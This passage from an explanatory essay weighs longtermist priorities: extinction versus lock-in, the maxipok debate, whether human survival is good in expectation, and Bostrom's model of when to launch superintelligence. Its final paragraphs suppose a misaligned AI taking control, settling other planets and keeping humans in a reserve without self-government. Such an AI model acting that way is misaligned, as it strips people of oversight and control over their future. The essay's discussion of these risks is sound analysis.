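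MacAskill also reported a small survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. Respondents ranked causes by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of power came first, followed by misaligned AI that seeks power. AI's effect on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with how the world is governed after advanced AI. Biological risks came fifth, and the rights of AI systems came seventh. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of attendees. The results are some evidence that a few specialists have changed their priorities, but they do little to show that the change is right.

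These communities have changed their opinions more than their allocation of money and labour. MacAskill thought they still devoted perhaps 10 to 100 times as much of both to AI safety as to work on concentrated power. Someone could therefore agree that misaligned AI is the bigger danger and still think the next researcher should work on preventing dictatorship.

### Whether anything except extinction lasts

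The participant who had raised the question was still drawn to the older view. Most attempts to change the distant future fail. If half the effect of an action disappears each century, less than a millionth of it remains after two thousand years. Extinction cannot be reversed, so its effect does not fade this way, and it looks like the surest form of lock-in. On this view, a charity that wants to influence the next billion years should work to prevent human extinction and treat dictatorship as a terrible but probably temporary evil.

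Critics of this view reply that future institutions may last much longer than past ones, because identical AI systems could keep enforcing the same constitution. Space settlement could also make divisions of power permanent. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it across light years, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. Even a dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, during which advanced AI might arrive and make his rule permanent. The critics think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

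One reader of the argument doubted that AI would make values so stable. An AI that keeps learning may come to read the words of its constitution differently, just as judges now read "cruel punishment" differently than judges did two centuries ago.

Extinction is not a perfect lock-in either. If people prevent a plague this year but something else kills everyone thirty years later, preventing the plague will have had little effect on the distant future. Another species might also replace us. The participant came to give somewhat more weight to risks other than extinction, but worried that this was partly deference to fashion.

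Supporters of the preservation criterion must also account for uncertainty about whether a dictatorship would last. Value extermination is permanent by definition, so a dictatorship that falls after eighty years does not qualify. The criterion gives a strong reason to prevent a lasting dictatorship, but it does not help estimate how likely any particular dictatorship is to last.

### The dispute over maxipok

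Suppose that terrorists have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, and that a strong world government could reduce this to zero. The government would also lock in authoritarian rule and make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. The future is worth 0.99 on average without the government and 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

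Maxipok's critics use this example to show that the rule can make the future worse. They think its supporters assume that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. If that were true, only the chance of reaching a near-best future would matter. It might be true if every society that survived eventually adopted the best values, or if a good future were easy to achieve. It might also be true if the best use of resources were so much better than any other that the future's value depended on whether civilisation chose it.

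The critics find none of this convincing. An immortal dictator could live forever without becoming wiser, or could learn what was good and not care. Different groups may also divide the stars. If a third of the stars went to people who used them in the best way and the rest went to waste, the future would be worth about a third of the maximum, even if the best use was a million times better than the others. One reader pointed out that this argument holds only if there are few groups. With thousands of groups, good and bad uses might average out to about the same value in every future, and avoiding extinction before the division would again matter most.

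Others object that the critics are attacking a stronger claim than Bostrom made. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The stronger claim, "strong maxipok", is that nearly everyone who wants the best outcome from an impartial point of view should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. One defender found it plausible that most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes would destroy more than 90% of the future's value. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them.

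A simple rule also has political advantages. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should govern it. The critics' alternative is to work on any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That would include the authoritarian world government, but rivals could disagree about whether almost any policy helped or harmed. The example of that government refutes strong maxipok as a universal principle, but it doesn't show that people would do better by following the alternative.

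The preservation criterion has a similar weakness when used as a pass-fail test. Human values would still shape a world with 5% less of what people care about, so the authoritarian government might pass. Using the criterion to set priorities therefore requires asking how much influence human values keep, and which values keep it.

### Whether human survival is good in expectation

All these comparisons assume that h is positive, but humans could spread suffering through space as well as happiness. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered whether an impartial person should want humanity to survive at all.

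They first imagined that civilisation would spread much as it is now, with its farms and wild animals. The result depended on how much each animal's mind counted. When they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, the future came out positive, because most of the weight went to humans with fairly good lives. When they used the square root of that number, it came out negative, because the suffering of small wild animals counted for far more. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person then counts for a hundredth of a person instead of a ten-thousandth. Other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result.

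Their more general argument is that future people or machines might value what we would value after reflection, or things we consider neutral, but are unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. Few people want suffering for its own sake, while many want others to be happy. Powerful beings are therefore likely to create more happiness than misery on purpose. They could still cause great misery as a side effect, as people have done to chickens to get cheap meat, and someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may find this risk decisive.

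Survival also has option value, the benefit of leaving a choice open until someone is better able to make it. If humanity survives, wiser descendants could decide not to settle space, whereas extinction would remove the choice. In one calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the future a 90% chance of being worth between −0.9 and 0.9, and option value added only 0.07. Option value is small because the people most likely to reject a bad expansion are those who would probably have expanded well, and an indifferent AI would not consider whether to expand at all.

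Option value depends on who survives and what they can still do. The people in the reserve cannot stop the AI systems from settling other planets, so their survival keeps almost no choices open for humanity, however wise they become.

The possibility of successors gives pessimists a further reason to want humanity to survive. Suppose Ana thinks the human future is worth −0.2, but that extinction would leave a 50% chance of another civilisation worth −0.5. Extinction then has an expected value of −0.25, so she should prefer human survival. The same possibility somewhat weakens Chris's reason to prevent extinction. He thinks the human future is worth 0.5 and the alternative civilisation 0.4, so extinction has an expected value of 0.2 and preventing it gains 0.3 instead of 0.5.

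Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that efforts against extinction look good on most views that judge actions by their results, partly because they also promote peace and prevent smaller disasters. A supporter of the preservation criterion who values kindness to animals has as much reason as a utilitarian to ask whether h is positive, even though a galaxy of human-run slaughterhouses would satisfy some versions of the criterion.

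### What delay costs people now alive

Most people who would gain from a safer long-term future do not exist yet. Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway but have no duty to create happy lives. In 2003 Bostrom noted that a person-affecting utilitarian could not simply put safety first. Extinction would cut about 40 years from each living person's life, which is terrible but comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If advanced technology could greatly extend lives, delaying it would also mean that many people die before it arrives.

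*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In the paper's simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit falls to about 33%.

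People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]. Here p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400 in this model). If the logarithm is not positive, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%.

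| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if safety hardly improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate, but even these are tiny compared with the 10 million years that a total utilitarian would accept to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

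The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a delay of one or two years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of humanity. The model's constant annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, is about three times as high because it is the same for a healthy child as for an old man.

In Bostrom's more complicated models, safety research goes fastest once researchers have a system to study, so the best policy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing research into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

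In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström called such arguments for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic objected that the risk in Bostrom's model could also mean the expected share of people who die. The 97% limit might then allow killing nearly everyone to give a few people very long lives. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable. In a further discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a better view.

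People acting in their own interest may accept even more risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. For example, an elderly billionaire with a chance of living for centuries might launch a system that most parents would want to keep in the laboratory.

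A life-expectancy calculation also leaves out who runs the world. Bostrom points out that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, and plausibly as high as 100% on his assumptions, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. If AI systems kept people in a reserve and gave them perfect health, each could expect to live for 1,400 years, and their world would score very well on the simple model. But people alive today who want their children to govern themselves, or want human music to reach other stars, would have lost something the model doesn't measure. To include that loss in the model, they would have to say how many extra years of life would make up for it, and a parent and a dying patient could reasonably give very different answers.
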